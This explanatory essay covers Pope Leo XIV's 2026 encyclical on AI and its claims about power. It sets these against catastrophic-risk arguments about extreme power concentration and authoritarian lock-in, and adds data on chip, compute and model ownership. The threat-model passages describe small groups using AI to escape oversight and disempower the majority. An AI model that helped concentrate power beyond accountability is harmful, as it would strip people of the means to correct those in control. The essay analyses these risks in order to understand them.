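# AI and the concentration of power: effects on work, family, education and politics, and the risk of catastrophe

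## What does the warning about a growing "culture of power" say?

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican. It is an encyclical, a long public letter of papal teaching, about how to protect the human person in a time of artificial intelligence (AI). Anna Rowlands, a theologian who holds a chair in Catholic social thought at Durham University, also spoke at the presentation. In her speech, which the Vatican published as *Address by Anna Rowlands* (2026), she said that the letter warns of "a growing culture of power" that is changing how people work, live as families, learn and govern themselves. That description is Rowlands's own. In the letter, Leo XIV mostly uses the phrase "culture of power" for something narrower.

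The warning is part of a wider debate about whether AI gives fewer people control over decisions that affect many. Political economists and AI safety researchers have both written about this at length, according to *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025). The Catholic Church has now joined the debate, though these groups do not all fear the same thing.

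### Two senses of the phrase

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, describes a culture of power as one in which resources and the ability to dominate tend to set the agenda and the criteria for decisions. This description comes in the fifth and last chapter, which turns from AI's effects on society to "the yet more tragic issue of war" and covers the return of war as an instrument of policy, the growth of arsenals, autonomous weapons and the weakening of international institutions. Leo describes a rivalry between states that want to keep their supremacy and states that want to take it from them. He sees a "false realism" behind this rivalry, the belief that war belongs to human nature and that there is no alternative to preparing for it. AI accelerates the problem by making the decision to strike faster and less personal. *Presentation of Magnifica Humanitas*, by the Laudato Si’ Action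 Platform, a Catholic initiative, also ties the phrase to war.

Rowlands applies the phrase "culture of power" to daily life. Later in the same address she also uses it in the Pope's way, for a culture of "polarisation and violence". The Italian version, *Discorso di Anna Rowlands* (2026), has *cultura del potere* in both places, so the wording doesn't distinguish the two senses. The broader sense was deliberate, however. In an article after the launch, which Durham University republished, Rowlands wrote that new technologies are "rescripting work, education, politics and warfare" and that they are bound up with new cultures of dominating power.

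The letter gives Rowlands some support. Leo writes in one sentence that the culture of power "infiltrates society" and changes relationships and behaviour. He also discusses schools, work, families and democracy at length, but in the fourth chapter and under other headings. Rowlands has in effect gathered material from several chapters under a phrase that the Pope uses mainly in the last one.

She does so because she finds the same habit of mind in both places. An army that picks targets by algorithm turns victims into data. Leo similarly complains that people come to count for the results they produce under what Pope Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. This is a reasonable reading, but sharing an attitude doesn't establish that the two have the same cause. A firm that screens job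 applications responds to costs and competitors, while an army responds to enemies and ministers, so one could change without the other. The two senses also require different evidence, with military budgets and treaties relevant to the first and wages, classrooms, households and elections to the second. Rowlands offered no measurements for the four areas she named, nor would a short launch address normally include them, so her sentence is best taken as a hypothesis about those areas.

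### What the basic terms mean

*Power over others* is the ability to get people to do or accept things they would not otherwise choose. A manager who sets the weekly rota has this power over the staff. Rowlands understands power more broadly, as "the capacity to cultivate this world together", and she asks for power to be shared rather than ended.

*Domination* means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her without giving a reason is dominated even if the landlord is kind, and she will probably think twice before complaining about the boiler. Rowlands borrows Augustine's phrase *libido dominandi*, the desire to dominate, which names a vice in the person who holds power. The definition used here instead describes the position of the person subject to that power, so domination can exist even where nobody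 has the vice. For example, a company with excellent intentions may still be able to make overnight changes to a service that millions of people depend on.

*Leverage* is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, votes, obedience or attention. Bus drivers have a good deal of it because a strike can disrupt a whole town. *Concentration of power* is a shift of control over decisions that affect many people into fewer hands. If one chain buys all three pharmacies in a town, one head office now sets the prices and opening hours, even if nobody is worse off at first. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm that is hard or impossible to reverse. For example, a large dam holds on almost every day, but a single failure could destroy the town below it.

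An *AI model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers set these numbers through *training* rather than by hand. A computer runs the model on large amounts of text, images or other data, compares the output with a target, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this a vast number of times. Leo XIV therefore calls such systems more "cultivated" than "built", and adds that even their designers have only a limited understanding of how they work. *Compute* is the chips and data centres used to train and run the models.

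A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general models of its time. Anthropic is one, and its co-founder Chris Olah sat on the panel with Rowlands. Rowlands reports that some people welcomed Olah's presence as a sign of serious engagement with the industry, while others saw naivety about corporate capture. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so others with the necessary computers can run and alter it. Customers of a closed model usually send their requests to computers that the developer or its partners control, and the developer can change the terms or end their access.

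### The related claim about catastrophe

Researchers on catastrophic risk make a claim that sounds much like Rowlands's, but with higher stakes. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes it in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to work on. She argues that AI systems could displace human workers and so take away much of ordinary people's economic and political power, while a tiny number of people control the systems without effective oversight. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, likewise describe a growing concern that very few people could gain unprecedented power and disempower the majority. In the extreme case, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or even person.

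The world is a long way from that. Hadshar (2025) notes that it is already unequal, with over 800 million people living on less than $3 a day and almost 6 billion living in countries without free and fair elections. But she also points out that no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The condition she fears would be a break with the present distribution of power, and it would take a strong mechanism to cause it.

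The loss of leverage is a large part of that mechanism. Throughout history, rulers have needed soldiers, clerks, workers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, if machines did all the economic and military work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings would lose their power. The argument depends on very extensive automation. Hadshar grants that AI may turn out less capable than this requires, that competition may keep good models in many hands, and that existing institutions may adapt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

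Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The survey was a Delphi study, which has several anonymous rounds so that participants can read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Power centralisation ranked among the five most severe risks, and the experts gave it a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years even if governments and companies took practical measures against it.

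Saeri and colleagues say that this figure summarises expert belief and is not a calibrated frequency. Their threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "authoritarian lock-in" (authoritarian rule so stable that later generations cannot change it). A large economy can recover from a loss of $100 billion, and an expert who had such a loss in mind was not predicting permanent rule by a few. The study is evidence that many specialists take the concentration of power seriously, but it does not estimate the probability that power becomes irreversibly concentrated.

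### Where the two claims meet and part

Although they use different terms, Leo XIV and Hadshar both worry about small groups that control a powerful technology and escape public oversight. Both also treat losing a say in decisions as a harm in itself, even for people who live comfortably. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar sketches a United States where elections continue and voters are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Neither concern depends on the technology malfunctioning, since an AI that does exactly what its operators want could serve the wrong operators very well. Leo XIV writes that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few".

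Concern for human dignity and concern about catastrophic risk differ over when the harm occurs and how much of it is enough to matter. In a Vatican News interview that appears in Light of Truth's *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’ will have enduring impact*, Rowlands said the impact on workplaces, families and political society "is now, and was yesterday". By the standard of human dignity, a system that unfairly rejects one person and leaves her no appeal has already wronged her, whatever happens later. To someone who studies catastrophic risk, the same case matters mainly as a possible step towards something worse, because a court or a new law could still put it right. They are most concerned with an outcome that nobody could put right, so even a modest probability of it counts for a lot. The two concerns also rest on different evidence. Researchers can look for present harm, but the case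 for a future catastrophe depends on a chain of steps, any of which might fail.

A culture of power, in the Pope's sense, is different from a concentration of power, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A world of many armed rivals has a great deal of the culture of power but perhaps rather little concentration. Hadshar concedes that there would be no risk of war between great powers if one country held all the power, though that would be the worst case of concentration. She does not recommend it, because she thinks regulation and international coordination offer other ways to manage the risk of war, and a contest for sole control might make the contestants more reckless in the meantime.

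### Owning AI, living with it, refusing it

Arguments about AI and power often treat three questions as one: who owns AI, who is affected by it, and who can refuse it. The answers can differ widely. When software ranks job applications, for example, a developer owns the model and an employer pays to use it. The applicant does neither and may never learn that the software exists, but her chance of an interview depends on it.

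Leo XIV observes that the main drivers of innovation today are private, often transnational parties with more resources than many governments. Ownership of an AI system may be divided, with one company holding the model, another the data centre and a third the chip designs. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, concentration increases upstream, from the models towards the inputs they need. Releasing a model's weights therefore reduces the developer's control over the model without changing who controls the chips.

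The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and considered developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing them. Those best placed to prevent a harm are therefore mostly not the people who would suffer it, so they have weaker reasons to prevent it. There are few measurements to compare with these judgements. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of who takes part in the shifts of power around AI and whom they affect, because there had been little earlier work on measuring either, but the index is mainly a design so far.

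Refusal is the hardest of the three to define, partly because it takes several forms. Rowlands asks that people at work, in schools and at home be free "to use these technologies or not", and free to withhold their support. That would help an employee who dislikes a chatbot, but not a job applicant who never used the software and needs a right of appeal and a named person who must answer for the hiring decision. Leo asks for both, and also for communities to be able to make their own choices before others set the standards.

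Even a formal right to refuse AI can be hard to exercise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that taking part in society will come to require AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations. A person could then refuse those systems only by giving up much else. A smaller version of this problem has already arisen in the workplace. In *Why Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical is resonating with tech leaders*, a podcast episode from the Catholic magazine America, Rowlands and the host discussed whether workers can cite the encyclical to claim a religious exemption from using AI. Such an exemption might protect a worker's conscience, but it would not give her a vote on what her employer does with AI or a way to stop the employer from hiring someone willing to use it.

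## What does Pope Leo XIV's encyclical argue about AI and power?

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and it was presented at the Vatican ten days later. The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which Leo XIII responded to industrial capitalism and began modern Catholic social teaching, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The new letter has five chapters and 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). The argument about AI and power is a small part of it, mostly in sections 95 to 110.

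Bazela (2026), in *From Rerum Novarum to Magnifica Humanitas*, reads the encyclical as a warning against technological determinism, the belief that technology drives every aspect of society and that people must therefore accept technological systems as they are. Leo has to reject that belief before he can discuss power, because if AI could only have turned out one way, it would be pointless to ask who decides what it is like. The label "anti-AI Pope" fits the letter badly, though Giraud, in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism*, recalls that some observers used it to criticise Leo before publication.

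Pope Leo opens the encyclical with a choice between two biblical building projects, the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. In Bazela's account, Babel stands for pride and concentrated power, while Jerusalem stands for humility and collaboration.

### The argument in six steps

The steps below follow the logic of the argument, which differs slightly from the order of the text.

1. Private companies, and no longer states, are the main drivers of innovation (section 5).
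2. When a few of them control platforms, data and computing power, that control becomes opaque and escapes oversight (section 95).
3. AI amplifies the power of those who already have money, expertise and data (section 108).
4. Technology carries the choices of the people who make it, so it is not neutral (section 104).
5. Aligning AI with human values is therefore not enough if a few people choose the values (section 107).
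6. Society has to "disarm" AI, which means freeing it from monopoly and from the race for dominance (section 110).

The process in the third step can reinforce itself. Suppose a large bank and a village credit cooperative both pay for the same AI model. The bank gains more from it because it has decades of loan records and a department of specialists to adapt the model. It can then spend the extra profit on more data and more specialists. The cooperative may fall further behind even if the model leaves it better off than before.

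The fourth step is easiest to see when a system makes errors, as all systems do. A company that builds software to detect fraudulent welfare claims has to decide how many honest claimants the agency should investigate for each cheat it catches. Mathematics can't settle that number, so somebody chooses it, perhaps without noticing, and the choice affects the claimants.

*Alignment*, in the fifth step, means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. Researchers usually worry that this will fail. Leo's objection applies even if it succeeds, because a company that could make a model follow any values it liked would gain power over other people.

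### The technocratic paradigm and the five principles

The six steps rest on the idea of the technocratic paradigm, which Pope Francis developed in *Laudato Si'* (2015), his letter on the environment. Francis objected to deciding everything by a way of thinking suited to controlling objects, though he did not object to efficiency itself. A hospital that measures its nurses only by patients seen per hour will count the time a nurse spends sitting with a frightened man as a loss. If everyone accepts that measure, whoever owns the faster system wins the argument about how to run the hospital, and nobody has to silence the nurse. The paradigm therefore gives power to those who hold the technology, even when they don't seek it.

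Leo tests uses of AI against five principles of Catholic social teaching. The *common good* is the social conditions that allow everyone, alone and in groups, to flourish, so a rise in total output fails the test if it ruins those conditions for some people. The *universal destination of goods* means that the goods of the earth exist for everybody. It permits private property but attaches duties to it. On this view, a company may own a model, but its ownership does not settle who ought to benefit from the model.

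*Subsidiarity* holds that decisions should be made at the most local level able to make them. Pius XI gave the classic statement in 1931, when he was worried about states taking over the work of smaller groups, but the principle applies just as well to a distant supplier that sets the rules for every clinic using its software. *Solidarity* is a firm commitment to the good of all, including strangers in other countries. *Justice* means giving people what they are due, both in how they are treated and in what share they receive.

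These principles rule out a lot, but they can conflict. Solidarity may require a global body to distribute the gains of AI, while subsidiarity gives a reason to distrust such a body. Subsidiarity also depends on a judgement about which level is "able" to decide. A frontier developer could claim that only its own staff understand the models well enough to make safety decisions, and a government could claim the same for its security services. Subsidiarity usefully puts the burden of proof on those who want to centralise, but it provides no standard for judging when they have met it.

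### War and AI weapons

From section 182, Leo discusses war, where what he calls the culture of power is most visible. One of his concerns about AI weapons is speed. If software proposes targets faster than officers can examine them, an officer may have less than a minute for each, and the human approval that the rules require becomes a formality. His other concern is that killing becomes less personal. The officer relied on the software, the programmer never chose a target, and the manufacturer only met the specification, so after a wrongful strike each can blame another. Pope Francis had already told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

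The chapter connects these weapons to the "false realism" that treats war as part of human nature. States that believe this prepare for war, their rivals see the preparations and respond, and the response seems to confirm the belief. AI makes this cycle harder to stop, because a government that fears a faster opponent has a reason to remove its own human checks first.

Leo is right that the belief helps to produce its own evidence, but any one government may still be right to act on it. A state that gives up AI weapons alone may fall under the power of a neighbour that kept them, which is also a form of domination. The way out is a limit that binds all the rivals and that each can check. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union managed this for missiles, which satellites and inspectors could count. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what software a drone runs,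 or whether an officer will be consulted in a crisis. International institutions would have to arrange such checks, and Leo laments in the same chapter that these institutions are getting weaker.

His account deals mainly with rivalry between states. Autonomous weapons could also shift power inside a country, because a ruler who had them would depend less on soldiers who might refuse an order. This possibility would connect the encyclical's arguments about concentrated control and about war, which Leo develops separately.

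### Facts, moral judgements and faith

The first three steps are factual claims that evidence could disprove. Whether the first is true depends partly on what one measures, since companies build the leading models, while governments still pay for much basic research and can restrict chip sales. The second step claims both that a few firms have control and that their control escapes oversight. Control by a few firms does not imply a lack of oversight. In many places a single company owns the electricity grid, yet a public regulator sets its prices and inspects its books. Leo therefore needs evidence that oversight of AI fails, as well as evidence that the industry is concentrated.

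The third step is the least certain, because AI can also help people with the least expertise, such as a tenant who can't afford a lawyer and uses a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord. AI might narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users while widening the gap between all users and the owners of the systems. Whether the third step holds would then depend on which gap is meant.

The fourth step mixes fact and interpretation. Leo's argument depends only on the modest claim that designers make choices which affect other people, and hardly anyone would deny that. Some writers go further and hold that certain technologies favour certain political arrangements, whoever uses them.

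The fifth and sixth steps are moral. Data about market shares cannot show that a few people ought not to choose the values of a system that millions use. That conclusion also requires the premise that people are entitled to a say in the rules they live under. Leo bases this premise on human dignity, which Christians believe comes from God's creation of every person in his image. Someone who believes in democracy can reach the same premise without God, and a non-believer can accept all six steps.

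The encyclical's principles depend on faith more than its proposed steps do. The universal destination of goods rests on the belief that creation is a gift to everyone, and an owner who doesn't share that belief could ask why her property comes with duties to strangers. There are secular answers, such as that every fortune depends on laws and infrastructure that others maintain, but they may support different duties. *Vizi e virtù di una grande enciclica* (2026), an otherwise critical commentary in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, says that believers and secular readers alike can immediately understand the letter's central idea, that a person cannot be reduced to data, a profile or a cog.

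None of the six steps concerns irreversible catastrophe. Leo doesn't argue that a complete concentration of power would be permanent, and his demand to free AI from monopoly assumes that people can still undo one. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), a review in the AI publication Transformer, criticizes him for never discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking, or acknowledging the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. It finds the omissions odd because the Vatican's own *Antiqua et Nova* discussed both in January 2025.

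The second step could be taken further. If control escapes oversight, those who have it may be able to block later attempts to restore oversight, and eventually such attempts might become impossible. Leo doesn't take the argument that far. His letter therefore supports catastrophic-risk researchers' view of who holds power and why that is wrong, but offers no support on whether the condition could become permanent.

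### The objections from economics

Two newspaper critics think, for different reasons, that Leo is unfair to markets or to the technology. In *Agua de Trara* (2026), a columnist for the Spanish outlet Libertad Digital argues from history. He lists some thirty innovations of the last 250 years, from the steam engine and vaccines to mobile telephones, and observes that people could misuse any of them. But they spread far beyond a minority, and countries such as Burkina Faso and Mozambique now have millions of internet users. He sees no reason to "disarm" AI when earlier inventions did so much good without being disarmed.

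This history is a fair reply to the prediction that only the rich will use AI, but a weaker reply to Leo, because his complaint is about control. A farmer in Mozambique who checks crop prices on his phone really benefits, and that counts toward the common good, but he gains no influence over the company that runs the service. Several inventions on the list also spread under rules that limited their owners. Governments licensed broadcasters, tested drugs and regulated electricity prices, so the history doesn't show how, without such rules, these technologies would have affected who held power.

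The same columnist argues that productivity is the main source of social equality and that redistribution favours oligarchies and spreads poverty. He thinks the Vatican fails to understand how people act, except in *Centesimus Annus*, the 1991 letter in which John Paul II gave the market economy a qualified endorsement. He is partly right, since a poor country can't become comfortable by redistributing what it has. But higher productivity increases the amount there is to divide without determining who gets it. The United States and Denmark are both very productive, but Denmark redistributes more and has much less income inequality.

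He also calls the comparison with Babel absurd, because Babel means the confusion of languages and AI translates between them almost instantly and for free. In Genesis, however, the builders start with a single language, and the confusion comes later and ends their project. Leo's comparison is about what people with a common language and a great deal of power decide to build, so the objection about translation misses his point.

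Il Foglio's commentator makes the more serious objection, that Leo XIV presents legitimate but unproven fears as established facts. These include AI monopolies, new dependencies, rapid job losses and a "colonialism" of data. When Leo XIII wrote in 1891, the commentator points out, factory chimneys had been smoking in Manchester for a century and statistics documented urban poverty, but AI has no such history yet. He also argues that what looks like a list of topics in the encyclical is a causal chain. It runs from data to the people who produce it, then to the work taken from them, to concentrated markets, and finally to the regulation and welfare meant to correct the result. If the first link is wrong, he argues, the rest of the argument fails.

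The criticism of Leo's tone is sound when applied to his predictions about jobs, which he could have hedged without weakening his argument. The criticism of the chain is less damaging to his argument about power. Even if AI destroyed few jobs, the objection in the fifth step, that a few people choose the values of systems everyone uses, would still stand. The second step is the weak point, because real competition among many developers, or effective public oversight of a few, would greatly reduce the problems that the fifth and sixth steps are meant to correct.

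Waiting for evidence also lets harm continue. Leo XIII had good statistics on industrial poverty because several generations had lived in it. The case for waiting depends on whether the harm can be repaired later, so Leo XIV weakens his argument by leaving out irreversible risks. Someone who believes that a concentration of power might become permanent has a direct answer to Il Foglio, which is that by the time the proof arrived, nobody could use it. Leo XIV hasn't made that claim, so he has to rely on the weaker point that early correction is usually easier.

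### What would it mean to "disarm" AI?

In section 110, Leo uses the word to mean removing AI from monopoly and from the race for dominance, neither of which requires switching off any models. The word also suggests giving something up, and Libertad Digital's columnist takes it as hostility to an innovation, a broader reading than section 110 supports.

Ending a monopoly in AI and ending the race to develop it may be conflicting aims. Helping competitors is one way to end a monopoly, but it can speed up the race, with each developer cutting its testing short for fear of falling behind. Merging the developers into a single project could end the race, but it would create a monopoly. To achieve both aims, several independent developers and the governments behind them would have to accept common limits. Transformer's reviewer approves of Leo's criticism of the race for more powerful algorithms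 and larger datasets, but that criticism doesn't explain how anyone could leave the race without losing.

Several readers have found the letter vague. A columnist for the Philippine newspaper SunStar thinks it offers high principles without concrete guidance for policymakers and engineers. Leo asks for regulation, transparency and shared responsibility but doesn't explain how to put them into practice while the technology keeps changing. The columnist also suspects that Leo is too cautious, and that so much attention to lost jobs, manipulation and weapons may leave people anxious and unaware of AI's benefits.

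Popes have good reason to leave technical details to experts, and *Rerum Novarum* encouraged labour laws without drafting them. This is a weaker defence of what the encyclical leaves out about "disarming", which is a moral choice between two aims that can conflict. A Pope might be expected to say whether he would accept some more concentration of power for a slower race, or a faster race for less concentration.

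Transformer's reviewer objects instead that the remedies are too small. He finds Leo sensible on algorithmic bias, water use and control over data, but thinks much of the letter could have come from a 2022 paper on AI ethics. Leo proposes retraining for people who lose their jobs, which would help if unemployment were modest but would be useless if AI companies achieved the automation they are aiming for. Leo also mentions new taxes and a wider sharing of wealth, but gives no specifics.

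This criticism contradicts Il Foglio's, since one critic wants Leo to say less about a future that nobody can yet document and the other wants him to say much more. Leo keeps to systems much like the present ones, so his argument still holds if progress in AI slows down. But he says little about the case that worries Hadshar most, in which people lose their leverage because nobody needs their work.

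### Olah's reply and the question of closeness to industry

Chris Olah had the most direct interest of the speakers, because his company would be among those that Leo wants to restrain. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said that these incentives will influence even sincere people, so the world needs informed critics outside the laboratories who will tell the laboratories when they are failing.

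Olah's speech supports Leo's claim that good intentions are no safeguard. Olah is well placed to know, but the admission also suits a company that wants a reputation for candour, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence. He also comes close to the fifth step. Developers currently choose what character to give AI models, but he said that question belongs to the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large.

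Olah proposes a much milder remedy than Leo does. A critic can tell a company that it is making a mistake, but the company can ignore her. If the incentives are as strong as Olah says, a laboratory that listened and slowed down would be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't. His diagnosis seems to imply a need for rules that bind all the laboratories at once, but he doesn't ask for any in the speech.

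Olah then named three questions on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed. The first was the duty to the world's poor, because AI could displace labour on a very large scale while its development is concentrated in a handful of wealthy nations, and no mechanism exists to share the gains globally. The second was what it would mean for people and families to flourish when AI models are widespread. The third was the nature of the models themselves, in which his team finds internal states that function like joy, fear or unease. Transformer's reviewer thought Olah had put the need for global redistribution more clearly than the Pope, and called this a worrying sign.

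The three questions don't cover who should own or control frontier AI, and sharing the gains would not settle that. If AI companies paid everyone on earth a generous income but could stop the payments at any time, poverty would fall sharply, but nearly everyone would be subject to the companies' power. Olah's proposal and section 110 differ on this point, which would have been a good subject for the discussion at the Vatican.

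Leo replied that he accepted, on behalf of the Church, the invitation to walk together. Il Foglio's commentator welcomed this as an agreement on method, with the Church asking for more science and more openness. According to Rowlands, some people thought Olah's presence showed naivety about corporate capture, and they would presumably have heard the reply differently. Their worry applies more to the event than to the encyclical, which demands an end to AI monopolies and the race for dominance and so asks Anthropic to give up things that Olah says it is under pressure to pursue. But a place beside the Pope gives a company moral standing that its competitors and most of its critics lack, and the company keeps that standing whether or not it ever does what the encyclical asks.

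## How concentrated is control of AI, and what drives it?

Company accounts and outside estimates can be used to test much of Leo XIV's claim that a few firms control platforms, data and computing power. The degree of concentration varies across the industry. A chatbot depends on a model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre. Most large buyers get those chips mainly from one company, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. About five companies train the most capable models, though they often overtake one another.

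### Chips

Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of those buyers, earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was more than twice as much as a year earlier. Nvidia kept about 75% of its total revenue after direct production costs. Such a high margin suggests that customers have few good alternatives, although it also has to cover Nvidia's research. The figures are the company's own and, as is normal for quarterly results, unaudited.

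Google is the main exception to the industry's reliance on Nvidia. It holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to *Who owns the world’s compute?* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. A firm with its own chips is less exposed to Nvidia's prices. But designing them probably makes sense only for a firm that needs vast numbers of them, so small developers can't reduce their exposure this way.

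Nvidia depends on its customers too. According to Epoch AI's analysis of company disclosures, its four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, so losing any one of them would hurt. Nvidia also invests heavily in other companies, some of which use its chips. These stakes had reached $109.7 billion by late October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026).

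### Data centres and cloud

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) reached this total in the independent blog *Follow the CAPEX* by adding up the companies' own guidance. Amazon plans to spend the most, about $220 billion. These figures are plans rather than audited results, and include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

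Even these companies are finding the bill hard to pay. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), they spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and only Microsoft still took in more cash than it spent. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

The best available estimates of who owns the world's AI compute come from Epoch AI. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

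Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the sales that chip companies report, then allocates the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by comparing peak speeds. It then runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the middle result. The method leaves out chips smuggled into China and can't identify the owners of a significant minority of the total. The 71% figure is therefore approximate, but ownership would still look concentrated unless the figure were badly wrong.

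Nvidia's latest results suggest that the upward trend may not have continued. Its sales to the largest data-centre companies, or hyperscalers, rose 71% in a year, while its sales to smaller clouds, industrial firms and other businesses rose 195%. The hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue therefore fell from about 69% to about 56%. This is a sign that ownership is becoming less concentrated, but weaker evidence that control is, because Microsoft and Meta rent computing power from some of the smaller clouds. The figures also exclude the chips that Google designs for itself.

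Most of the companies that own the chips do not train the leading models themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100 equivalents, along with the main owners of the chips.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
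|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that time, and all five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs the systems that select the posts and advertisements people see. A new developer could in principle rent some of this compute.

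The ranges in the table are wide because most of the companies don't publish the numbers. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. Outsiders have to infer such basic facts from power bills and chip sales, which supports Leo's further complaint that control of this kind becomes opaque.

### Frontier models

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has come from the United States, as measured by Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

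Within the leading group, the order changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports these figures from an Epoch AI researcher. They measure how long each model led, so a company could stay in the lead for longer by replacing its own top model with a newer one.

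### Products and revenue

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), which reports on the company's prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The 2026 figures come from interim accounts, which are normally unaudited. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each accounted for at least $100,000 of Anthropic's revenue over the latest twelve months.

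Figures for OpenAI are less certain. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion for 2025. These come from an audited statement that OpenAI did not file publicly, but which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. On these figures, OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and by the following autumn Anthropic was earning more in a quarter than OpenAI had in all of 2025. This doesn't show which company is now larger, since OpenAI has presumably grown too. OpenAI has around one billion users, by Epoch AI's count, while Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

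The boundary between models and products may not last. When Anthropic released tools for sales and finance staff in February 2026, investors sold software shares worth about a trillion dollars, fearing that the tools would make existing programs obsolete. The investors may have been wrong, but if they were right, companies that now buy models to build products could end up competing with their suppliers.

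### Ties between the layers

Counting the companies in each layer understates the concentration, because many own parts of one another. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its November share sale. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, the chip manufacturer TSMC and Google's parent invested another $26 billion alongside that sale. Google rents computers to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it through Google DeepMind.

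These stakes give less formal control than their size suggests. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the strategic partners mostly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. Their influence comes more from their role as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft. A developer that fell out with its main supplier would struggle to find that much capacity elsewhere, although the supplier would also lose one of its largest customers.

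### Fixed costs

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a developer with more customers can spread the cost further. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). These costs therefore fell by about 73% per dollar of revenue.

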